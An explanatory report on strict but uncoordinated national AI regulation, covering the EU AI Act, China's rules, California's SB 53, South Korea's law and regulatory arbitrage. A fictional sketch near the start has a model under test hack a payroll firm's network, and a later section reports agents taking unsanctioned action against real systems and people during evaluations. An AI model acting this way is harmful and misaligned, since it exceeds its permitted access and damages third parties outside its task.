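# Fragmented worlds: strong national AI rules without international coordination

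## What a fragmented world of strict national AI rules is

States regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through their own laws, while the most capable AI models work across borders. In one possible future, the European Union (EU), China and other states each enforce strict AI rules, but the rules differ from place to place and no international arrangement connects them. Anyone who examined the regulators one by one would think this world well governed, but it might still be unsafe, and people who plan for the future of AI can easily overlook the difference.

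### A sketch of 2030

The following story is fiction, and so are its company, its blocs and their laws.

In the spring of 2030 a company finishes training a model that can write software, plan laboratory work and carry out tasks over the internet for days without help. The Atlantic bloc's regulator reads the company's risk documents, sends them back twice and then allows the sale. The Pacific bloc has strict rules on what an AI system may tell people about public affairs, so the company trains and sells a variant there that refuses to discuss a long list of subjects. The Southern bloc insists on examining the model's inner workings in a government laboratory. The company fears for its trade secrets, so it stays out of that market.

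All three regulators have staff, money and a record of heavy fines, but none supervised the testing. The company ran the tests over four months in a data centre in a fourth country, and in each bloc the legal duties start only when a model goes on sale there. During one test the model broke into the network of a payroll firm in the Pacific bloc. The engineers stopped the run and repaired the test environment. They told no regulator, since no AI rule obliged them to, and at the end of the year all three regulators reported full compliance.

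### The three conditions

A *regime* here means one jurisdiction's binding AI rules and the bodies that enforce them. The sketch shows *fragmentation*, which has three conditions: authorities enforce their rules, the rules differ in content, and the states do not coordinate. Without coordination, states do not align their rules, accept one another's checks or share what they learn about safety. A world missing any of the three conditions would have different problems.

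Without enforcement, this would be a world of weak regulation everywhere. The break-in at the payroll firm could happen there too, but a planner would be right to rate that world's governance as poor. It is harder to show that a law is enforced than that it exists. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) points out that some legal duties do not work in practice until officials write further rules. Funding under a national strategy may give the people affected by AI nothing they could enforce in court, and nobody punishes an organisation for ignoring voluntary guidance. A long list of AI laws is therefore weak evidence that a country meets this condition, and inspections, orders and fines are better evidence.

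If every state enforced the same law instead, the company could sell one version everywhere and could not escape any duty by moving its testing abroad. This world would not necessarily be safer. If the shared law imposed duties only when a model is sold, as the three invented laws do, it would not cover testing either. But anyone could find the gap in that one document and a single amendment could close it, whereas in the sketch several legislatures would each have to notice the same gap.

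States can also link their rules without making them the same. Under *mutual recognition*, each state keeps its own law but accepts checks by another state's authorities. The Pacific regulator could rely on the Atlantic regulator's reading of the risk documents and apply only its own rules on public affairs. States would need to agree on even less to exchange incident reports. If the fourth country had required a report of the break-in, the news could have reached the bloc where the damage occurred through such an exchange. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model AI regulation as a game between governments and companies and distinguish four global outcomes. One is harmonisation, in which they include mutual recognition, treaties and coordinated rulemaking.

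Differences between national rules are not in themselves what is wrong with a fragmented world, and coordination has drawbacks. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, coordination constrains national sovereignty, reduces experimentation with rules and can mean long negotiations among countries with different priorities. The report leaves open where coordination is necessary.

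### Frontier models and why their effects cross borders

Coordination matters most for the hazards posed by *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of work, from translation to programming, whereas older systems did one. In 2023 the British Government Office for Science similarly defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The term is relative, so a model can stop being a frontier model without changing, because better ones have appeared.

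Legislators who want a fixed threshold for frontier models often use the amount of computation that went into training. A Californian law of 2025 sets it at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) applied that threshold to published estimates and concluded that even France and Canada host no frontier developer, since France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere both fall below it. The typical state must therefore govern models that are, in the paper's words, "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax". In the wider category of "notable" models, Bengio and colleagues report that 64.5 percent of those from 2024 came from the United States and 24.2 percent from China.

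A model built in one country affects others in several ways, and regulators have more control over some than others. The most common is remote access, where the model runs in a data centre and users anywhere send it text over the internet and receive answers. A state can fine the company or block the service, but the data centre may be in another country. Many applications also depend on the same few models, so a fault in one can appear in hospitals, banks and schools in many countries at once.

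Copying is harder to control because anyone with enough hardware and a model's *weights*, the large set of numbers produced by training, can run the model without its developer. Some developers publish their models' weights. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the Government Office for Science, cites an estimate that an open-weight model matches a closed one's capability about three months later, and notes that users can easily remove an open-weight model's safeguards by training it further. A regulator can order a company to stop distributing weights but cannot recall the copies people already have.

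*Agents* are programs in which a model acts as well as answers, for example by running commands, logging in to services or sending messages. Their actions take effect wherever the target computer is. This has already happened during testing, as in the sketch. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each published accounts of agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people while evaluators were measuring their capabilities. The Institute alone recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. A rule that applies only once a model goes on sale would not have covered any of these events if the models had never been sold.

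Many AI harms stay within one country. If an employer's screening software discriminates against applicants there, that country's regulator can inspect the employer and order a remedy, whatever other states do.

### Scenario planning and its axes

*Scenario planning* is a way to prepare for the future when nobody can reliably estimate how likely different outcomes are. Planners write several *scenarios*, which are structured descriptions of possible futures rather than predictions, and ask how a policy would fare in each. The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its five AI scenarios and expects the real future to contain elements of each.

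Practitioners use axes to make the scenarios differ in ways that matter. An *axis* is a line between two opposite outcomes of something both important and uncertain. One example in the Government Office for Science's handbook *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) runs from high and steady productivity growth to low and fluctuating productivity. Crossing two axes gives a grid with a future in each of its four corners. *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method* reports that researchers have described this grid as the "standard" approach in scenario planning, but also that practitioners interpret it in very different ways and that it is less simple than it looks.

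Scenario exercises use few axes because *n* axes with two extremes each produce 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible futures. The Government Office for Science started its first AI exercise in 2023 with five axes, which gave 32 combinations. Its team removed the implausible or incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts then voted for the final five. The 2026 update scores six axes from 1 to 5, which in principle allows 5<sup>6</sup>, or 15,625, combinations, but it still has five scenarios. The toolkit recommends at least four or five hours for a workshop to build scenarios, which is enough time to describe four worlds in some detail but not thirty.

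Using only two axes leaves out some possible futures. The toolkit advises practitioners to begin with at least ten uncertainties and cluster them until two axes remain. In its worked example, about British society on the way to net zero carbon emissions, one axis runs from low to high "social cohesion and institutional trust". That axis combines three narrower ones: whether people own things privately or share them, whether businesses resist or accept emissions targets, and whether trust in government declines or recovers. No corner of the grid therefore describes a society that trusts its government but shares very little, so the scenarios can't be used to test a policy against one.

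A single scale for AI governance, from weak to strong, would combine how demanding the rules are, how well authorities enforce them, which hazards they cover, and whether states coordinate. This causes no problems as long as these factors rise and fall together. In a fragmented world they do not, because national rules and enforcement are strong while international coordination is absent.

*AI Scenarios 2030* avoids this merger because it has no axis for the strictness of regulation and scores security and global cooperation separately. But its cooperation axis also combines several things. At the low end, rivalry over powerful and militarised AI drives fragmentation and conflict, and at the high end, nations agree on shared governance standards. A peaceful world of strict but unconnected national regimes fits neither description. The closest of the paper's five scenarios is probably "Open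 Frontier", where Western regulations have little influence over the leading Chinese systems. That scenario scores 2 out of 5 on both cooperation and security.

### The puzzle

A single *governance-strength axis*, from weak to strong, can misplace the world in the sketch even when each regime is judged correctly. A planning team would find a demanding law and a capable regulator in each of the Atlantic, Pacific and Southern blocs, and would naturally place the whole world near the strong end. That placement would be sound for discriminatory hiring software but badly wrong for the break-in at the payroll firm.

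Every country's AI rules can be rated highly while what passes between countries remains poorly controlled. Bengio and colleagues write that, without strong international coordination, countries find it harder to deal with harms that one imposes on another, firms that relocate to avoid stricter rules, countries that lack the capacity to govern AI, and incompatible standards that can make safety measures less effective. The Government Office for Science says more flatly that because technology development is global, security "cannot be guaranteed unilaterally". Both are expert judgements drawn from existing research. Neither measures how much hazard strict, unconnected regimes would leave uncontrolled, which surely varies by hazard.

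### How far the present resembles this future

The three conditions were met to very different degrees in 2026, and enforcement was the most uneven. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated their own safety frameworks for frontier models in 2025. They described most risk management as voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to make some practices law. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, as of 30 July 2026. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied (risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting). But only 22 percent of the provisions were binding law, and none of the jurisdictions except the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on their findings. These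 figures come from a working paper and count every provision equally, whether it imposes a major duty or a minor one.

The sample leaves out the United States and China, where developers build most frontier models. Xiaotong Sun's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, from the University of Turku, describes how individual US states make rules while the federal framework of March 2026 opposes a new federal AI regulator. China does enforce its rules, but the enforcement Sun mentions was against counterfeit AI services. That protects domestic companies such as DeepSeek from imitators and is weak evidence of strict control over dangerous capabilities.

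The rules clearly differ in content. Sun traces the differences to the EU's commitment to fundamental rights, the American preference for private innovation and limited government, and China's aim of combining development with social stability. The rules also overlap considerably, since all three sort uses of AI by risk and have rules or proposals for labelling AI-generated content.

Some international coordination exists today, whereas the scenario has none. The G7 countries have a reporting process for developers of advanced AI, run through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Several governments' AI safety institutes work together in a network, the Council of Europe has a legally binding convention on AI and human rights, and China promotes cooperation through the United Nations. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) calls these loose arrangements a "weak regime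 complex", a phrase from Pouget and colleagues, and adds that no higher body can resolve the conflict when a company faces incompatible duties in two countries. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the declaration of the 2025 AI summit in Paris, even though both had previously worked with other governments on AI safety.

Countries today therefore enforce their AI rules less strictly, and have closer ties with each other, than they would in the scenario. To reach it, they would have to strengthen their laws and let their existing ties lapse or lose all practical effect. Lancieri and colleagues expect something in between, a "strategic fragmentation" in which states insist on independence in areas such as computing infrastructure and training data but still cooperate where it benefits them. Their forecast is based on a stylised model of how governments and companies bargain,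 and under it at least some regimes would stay connected.

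## What the EU, China and other states require, and how they enforce it

Real AI laws begin to apply at different points, unlike those in the invented blocs, which all began to apply when a model went on sale. The *trigger* of a duty is the event or property that makes it apply. In the EU it is usually offering a model on the market, in China launching a service for the public, and in California training a very large model. Regimes also differ in which risks they address, which foreign companies they reach, what a developer must disclose and to whom, and what an authority can do to a developer that breaks the rules.

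### The EU's duties for all general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats models and systems separately. A model is the trained component, and a system is a product built with it, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The rules for general-purpose models have applied to their *providers*, the companies that put them on the market, since 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, so that the authorities have a contact there.

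All providers must keep technical documentation. National authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises models, can request it. Providers must also inform companies that build products on their models about the models' capabilities and limits. They need a policy for respecting copyright and must publish a summary of the content they used for training.

Only the summary is meant for the public. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it describes public and private datasets and lists all the large publicly available ones, so that rights-holders can judge whether a developer used their work lawfully. This helps newspapers and photographers, but it is of little use to someone who wants to know whether a model could help an attacker break into a power station.

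Developers who publish a model under an open licence can be exempt from some of the documentation duties. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that they still need the copyright policy and the training summary, and that the exemption does not cover the most capable models. Models that were already on the market in August 2025 have a transition period until August 2027 under the Act as adopted. A company can therefore have different duties for two of its models on the same day, so an outsider needs to know which model is involved to judge whether the company is breaking the rules.

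### Extra duties for systemic risk

The Act imposes further duties on providers of models with *systemic risk*, roughly the EU's legal counterpart to frontier models. The European Commission says a model can qualify because it is very capable or has a significant impact on the EU's internal market for other reasons. As adopted, the Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold.

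The provider must notify the Commission of such a model. It must then evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (organised attempts to find weaknesses and ways to misuse it), and assess and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents to the authorities and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists these risks: incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, AI that escapes human control, cyberattacks, manipulation of people, and damage to fundamental rights. The EU legally requires model developers to examine a broader list of large-scale dangers than any other regime described here.

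It is harder to say how much testing is enough, and the EU left much of that question to a Code of Practice. Independent experts wrote the code in a process with nearly 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary and does not exempt signatories from the Act, but it gives them an accepted way to show that they comply.

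OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, as tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* reports. Meta has the same legal duties as its rivals but has to demonstrate compliance in another way, which the AI Office must judge on its merits instead of checking it against an agreed text. If many developers refused to sign, this work could easily overwhelm a small office.

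### What the Commission can do to a developer

These duties were binding for a year before the Commission gained the power to punish breaches on 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office first requests documents and other information. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model, then demand corrective measures, and in serious cases restrict the model's availability in the EU.

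The last step goes beyond a ban on new sales. In September 2026 the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. A recall would work best on a model that runs only in its developer's data centres, because nobody can recall published weights.

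Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The same limits apply to a provider that ignores a request for information, answers it misleadingly or obstructs an evaluation, even if its model turns out to be safe.

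The AI Office also supervises AI systems when one company makes both the model and the product, as with most of the best-known chatbots, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. For these systems, it can inspect premises, interview people, and impose penalties that grow until the company complies. Mondaq describes inspections and interviews only for systems; for models, it describes requests for information and evaluations. This difference could matter when the AI Office wants to know what happened inside an AI lab rather than how a chatbot responds to users. National authorities supervise most other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees those that the EU's own institutions use.

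An investigation can start with information from outside the EU's AI Office. The office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers and another for companies that build on someone else's model. These companies have a statutory right to complain, and Mondaq expects a well-supported complaint to be enough to open an inquiry. The channels may be more useful than they appear, because a regulator that relies on a developer's documents sees mainly what the developer chose to write down.

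### The first information requests

The Commission used its new powers within a month, sending its first requests for information to providers of general-purpose AI models. Sources disagree on the date. Mondaq gives 29 August 2026, while Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's date is more credible because he is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, the kind of company that received the requests. The later date probably comes from the announcement. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, wrote about the requests on LinkedIn during the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

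Regnier told journalists on 1 September that more than 30 companies in total had received letters about copyright or the safety and security of models. Mondaq applies that figure to the copyright group alone, which would make the total larger. Regnier's version is the better one to use because he was speaking for the institution that sent the letters.

The safety requests covered security, independent external evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The copyright requests went to companies that had not published a training summary and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. If Mondaq is even roughly right about the size of that group, a good number of providers were still ignoring one of the Act's simplest duties after it had applied for a year without enforcement.

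The Commission has not named the recipients. According to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*, Regnier called the letters "simple requests for information" and said the dialogue with all the companies was continuing. MLex says the companies are in the United States, Europe and Asia, and Arab 48 says some are Chinese. The EU has therefore acted on its claim to regulate foreign developers, at least by writing to them.

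These "simple" requests went to providers of models, which would be unwise to treat them as optional. On Mondaq's reading of the Act, a model provider can be fined for ignoring a request altogether. The legal term "simple request" could mislead because, for AI systems under the AI Office's supervision, a company may decline to answer one and risks a fine only if it answers falsely.

In October 2026 the Commission was still reviewing the replies. A request comes before any formal proceedings and does not establish that a company has done anything wrong. No account published up to early December reports that the Commission has used its new powers to fine a model provider or to restrict or recall a model.

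### How many people supervise the most capable models

Shortly before the powers took effect, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluating frontier models, known as A3, had 36 staff. Drawing on reporting by Politico, tportal gives 37 officials, and Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* cites an estimate of about 35 from the AI researcher Théophile Touzet. The highest and most official figure comes from Virkkunen, who told a member of the European Parliament in a written reply that the AI safety unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

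So 36 is about right for the unit as a whole, but it overstates the number of people who can test a model, because the European Commission (2026) recruits legal officers, paralegals and operations specialists for its enforcement units as well as technologists. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) reports an addition of 38 people to the AI Office's staff. This figure is so close to the existing size of A3 that it may well describe the same people, so it would be risky to count them as new recruits.

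The AI Office is larger, with about 145 employees, but most of them do other work. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) reports that A3 and the unit for regulation and compliance together employ 71 people, and that the Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the two during 2027. If it fills them all and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people. Touzet thinks supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* discusses a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 for general-purpose models by 2030. Both figures are judgements about a job nobody has done before, but by either one, the planned growth is too small.

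Past recruitment gives little reason to expect faster growth. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office had more than 125 staff at an earlier stage and planned to add 35 by the end of that year, for a total of about 160. It has not reached that number. Fixed EU pay scales make it hard to compete with salaries at AI companies, and A3 had no permanent head from the middle of 2024 until the end of 2025. The Office has still hired some well-regarded researchers, and it can consult a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and its new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. Contracting outside experts to fill the gaps would be difficult because, according to Lawfare, the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models is even smaller.

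A small staff also has to choose which risks to look at first. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, warns in Dagens PS against spending all enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control just because those risks are in the headlines. The warning is fair for discrimination and manipulation, but national authorities can deal with many of those harms, while A3 is the only part of the EU's structure with the job of checking how developers handle the largest harms.

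### Delays and new bans in the EU

The EU gave the rules for models an enforcer but postponed another large part of the Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delays the rules for *high-risk systems*, which the Act regulates strictly because of where people use them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), rules for systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit, education, policing and migration will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026. Rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts will follow on 2 August 2028.

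The legislators said they extended the deadlines because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The Commission had originally proposed tying the new dates to the readiness of the standards. The final text sets fixed dates instead, so companies cannot count on another extension if the standards are late again.

For some systems, the delay may last beyond those dates. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply has to meet them only if its maker later changes the design significantly. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 could go on selling it for years without meeting requirements that a competitor launching in January 2028 must meet at once. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

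The AI Act's specific requirements for hiring software are still a year away, although general laws against discrimination already apply. The EU has the strongest rules on paper, but it is further along in supervising frontier models, where national control is hardest, than in supervising the uses of AI it could control most easily, such as hiring.

The Omnibus also added to the practices the Act had banned since February 2025, which include social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images and most emotion recognition at work and in schools. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. A provider can break this ban unintentionally if users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain such material without significant technical changes and the provider has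 no adequate safeguards. Someone who only uses a system breaks the ban only by using it to produce such material.

Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, more than double the maximum for model providers. National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement, and victims can go directly to court. The EU also acts on AI through the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. On the first day of the ban, the Commission used that law to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps, The Brussels Times (2026) reported. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the Commission had also used it in January 2026 to open a formal investigation of the platform X over sexual images made with its AI tool Grok.

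### China

China has no single AI act. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, leads a group of ministries and agencies that issue separate rules for each kind of service. The University of Turku comparison describes this approach as small steps and targeted cuts.

The main rules for language models are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which seven departments issued in 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. A laboratory could train a very capable model and keep it in-house without coming under the Measures, though other Chinese laws would still apply.

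In China, Article 17 also requires the provider of any service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. This wording is broad enough to cover most chatbots for the general public. The comparable EU rule only requires providers to notify the Commission of models with systemic risk, so the Chinese regulator is involved with ordinary chatbots that the EU would not examine individually.

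China requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bars them from generating material that incites subversion of state power, harms national unity or promotes terrorism. Other provisions resemble European rules, such as those against discrimination, intellectual property infringement and the unlawful use of personal data. When a provider discovers illegal content, it must stop generating it, remove it, adjust the model and report to the authorities. During an inspection, it must also explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works. Most of this disclosure goes to the state, whereas the EU also requires a public summary of training content.

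The Measures apply to foreign services offered to the Chinese public. If one breaks the rules, Article 20 lets the Cyberspace Administration call on other bodies to take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking it. China can therefore enforce its rules against a company that has no office, staff or assets in the country, but only by cutting off access.

The Measures refer mainly to other laws for penalties, including those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Where those laws do not cover a violation, authorities can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 raised the maximum fine for the most serious breaches of network security to 10 million yuan, a little over a million euros. The amendments also put AI into a national statute for the first time. The new article tasks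 the state with supporting research, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk assessment, but contains few concrete instructions for developers.

The ministries set more detailed obligations. In a trial guideline of April 2026, ten departments tell organisations that work on AI to set up ethics committees, and link the committees' reviews to the filing of algorithms. Government departments organise an additional expert review for systems that can sway public opinion, affect people's emotions or make autonomous decisions where safety is at stake. The last category comes closest to the EU's concern with loss of control, but it depends on what a system does and has no threshold for model size like the EU's.

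Rules on human-like services, such as AI companions, followed in July 2026. The December 2025 draft set strict requirements on emotional manipulation and the protection of minors, and required separate consent before a company could use what people tell their companion. Chinese regulators wrote separate rules for this kind of product, while the EU relies largely on its general ban on manipulative techniques. Specific rules are easier to apply, but according to the University of Turku comparison, new applications can appear before any rule exists for them.

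The Cyberspace Administration of China has extended its "Qinglang" (Clean Cyberspace) campaigns from algorithm transparency to AI misuse, and local regulators have acted against services that operated without filing. In February 2026, China's market regulator published five cases of unfair competition in the AI sector, including counterfeit DeepSeek services.

Penalties may be a poor measure of strictness in China. Where a service must complete an assessment and a filing before it can operate without legal risk, a provider that expects trouble will change the product or delay the launch, so no fine is recorded. The EU checks most models after they reach the market, so strict supervision there should eventually produce visible cases. Comparing fines alone would therefore make China look laxer than it is, while comparing filings would overstate its strictness by treating every approved customer-service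 chatbot as evidence of effective AI safety regulation.

### The United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and the rules that bind frontier developers come from the states. The most important is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and it places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

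These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit *catastrophic risk*, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Causes include help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's control. The law does not cover discrimination or ordinary misinformation, which fall under other statutes.

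A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also notify California's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. The law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. California's authorities enforce the law mainly by holding a company to its own published framework. Unlike the EU's AI Office, they have no power under this law to evaluate a model themselves or to take it off the market.

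New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, takes a similar approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. Each additional state adds another deadline and another office for developers to track, though the duties overlap heavily.

How long the state laws will last is uncertain. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The White House's policy framework of March 2026 would let states keep their rules on consumer protection and government purchasing but would stop them from regulating the development of models, which would override SB 53. But only Congress can give the framework the force of law, and the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to the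 University of Turku comparison.

Leading developers have also signed a voluntary White House accord on AI. A signatory that breaks its promises may suffer embarrassment but no legal penalty, so the accord is very weak evidence about binding regimes.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, imposes duties on "high-impact" uses of AI in fields such as health care, energy and hiring, and separate safety duties on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers of these models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the models' life cycle, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act also covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, and requires larger foreign companies to name a representative in South Korea.

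The Act is broad, but its penalties are weak. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000, and the ministry announced that it would impose no fines for at least a year. A government could cite the Act's breadth to appear strict, even though a fine this small would barely affect a developer's finances. The Act may still have some effect, because the ministry can investigate a company and order it to correct a breach, and large companies have reasons to avoid a public dispute with a regulator.

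### The regimes side by side

For the developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the highest fine would be €600 million in the EU, $1 million per violation in California and less than €20,000 in South Korea. The power to shut a company out of a market can matter more than any of these fines. Of the regimes in the table, the EU and China have that power most clearly. China has already acted against services that failed to file, while the EU has so far only asked questions.

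| | EU | China | California | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers a duty** | Offering a general-purpose model on the EU market; more duties for models with systemic risk | Offering a generative AI service to the public in mainland China; more duties for services that can influence public opinion | Training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | High-impact uses; training a model above a computing threshold |
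| **Which risks it addresses** | Weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, manipulation, fundamental rights; copyright for all models | Political and illegal content, social stability, personal data, minors, emotional manipulation | Catastrophic harm from weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control | Safety and rights in high-impact uses; safety of very large models |
| **Whom it reaches abroad** | Any provider that offers a model in the EU | Foreign services open to the Chinese public, by blocking them | Developers that meet the thresholds, wherever they are based | Companies whose conduct affects the Korean market or users |
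| **What developers disclose, and to whom** | Documentation to regulators and companies that use the model; incidents to regulators; training summary to the public | Security assessment, algorithm filing and, on inspection, training data to the state | Safety framework and model reports to the public; incidents to the state | Risk-management results to the ministry; notices to users |
| **Sanctions on paper** | Up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million for model providers; restriction, withdrawal or recall | Warnings, correction orders, suspension, blocking, and fines under other laws | Up to $1 million per violation | Correction orders; fines up to 30 million won |
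| **Enforcement in practice** | Information requests to more than 30 companies from August 2026 | Campaigns against misuse; action against unfiled services and counterfeits | Duties in force since January 2026, under threat of federal challenge | Grace period on fines for at least the first year |

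## How developers move activity to escape a strict regime

Regimes attach their duties to different events, so a developer can sometimes change which duties apply by changing where or how it works. *Regulatory arbitrage* means arranging an activity so that a less demanding rule applies. The United Nations University article *The AI Governance Arbitrage* compares it to merchants avoiding a king's tax by docking a few miles further along the coast. The merchants needed a harbour without a tax collector, but an AI developer may be able to work in a country with strict rules if those rules don't cover its activity. China's strict rules for public chatbots, for example, don't cover models that a company keeps in-house.

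### The game in one country

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe these moves in *AI regulation* as a game between one government and the companies it regulates. In this version, the government treats other countries' laws as fixed.

The government moves first by deciding whether to regulate. It may decline because it thinks the technology is harmless, or because policing evasion would cost more than the rules are worth. If it regulates, it normally begins with conduct on its own territory, where it has police and agencies and can detect violations most easily.

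A company facing strict rules can comply or evade. Evasion here means moving an activity to a place with lighter rules while still hoping to supply customers in the country the company left. The cost of evasion depends on the product. Cars have to enter through a port, where officials can seize them, while smugglers can hide drugs. A digital service doesn't pass through a port, and serving one more user costs very little, so its provider can evade much more cheaply.

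If a company evades the rules, the government can tolerate it or extend its enforcement abroad. For example, after a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in European data centres, the US Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018. The act requires American companies served with a warrant to hand over data wherever they store it. Competition authorities in the US and the EU had already extended their enforcement to cartels that raise prices at home, even if the members made their agreement abroad.

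Lastly, the company decides whether to stay. It leaves if compliance is too expensive and evasion either costs too much or seems likely to fail.

The game can end in four ways: there is no local regulation, companies adapt their products and comply, some companies comply while the government tolerates evasion by others, or companies withdraw from the market. None of these outcomes is final, because the players can repeat the steps whenever a law or a technology changes.

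Lancieri and colleagues consider evasion relatively rare, even among sellers of digital goods, partly because companies expect governments to extend their reach. They identify the available moves in their game but don't estimate how often companies choose each one.

### The developer's choice as an inequality

The company's decision in the second step can be written as a simple inequality. Evading pays when

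*C* > *pF* + *M* + *R*

where *C* is the cost of complying, *p* is the chance that an authority detects the evasion and punishes it, *F* is the fine, *M* is the cost of moving the activity, and *R* is the revenue the company loses by evading (strictly, the profit on that revenue). The product *pF* is the expected penalty.

The developer in the earlier example has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, so the EU could fine it up to €600 million under its 3 percent ceiling. Suppose €2 billion of that turnover comes from the EU and compliance would cost €150 million a year in testing, staff and delayed launches. Running the work elsewhere to evade the rules would cost €40 million a year, and the developer would lose another €20 million, or 1 percent of its EU revenue, because cautious customers would leave. If the developer puts the chance of the full fine at 10 percent, the expected penalty is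 €60 million. Evasion then costs €120 million in total, €30 million less than compliance, so the developer evades.

A better-staffed regulator could reverse this choice without any change in the law. At a 20 percent chance of punishment, the expected penalty is €120 million and evasion costs €180 million. The two options cost the same at 15 percent.

A larger market has the same effect. Suppose the chance of punishment is still 10 percent but the developer earns €6 billion of its €20 billion in the EU. The fine does not change, because it depends on worldwide turnover. But losing 1 percent of EU revenue now costs €60 million. This raises the cost of evasion to €160 million, so the developer complies.

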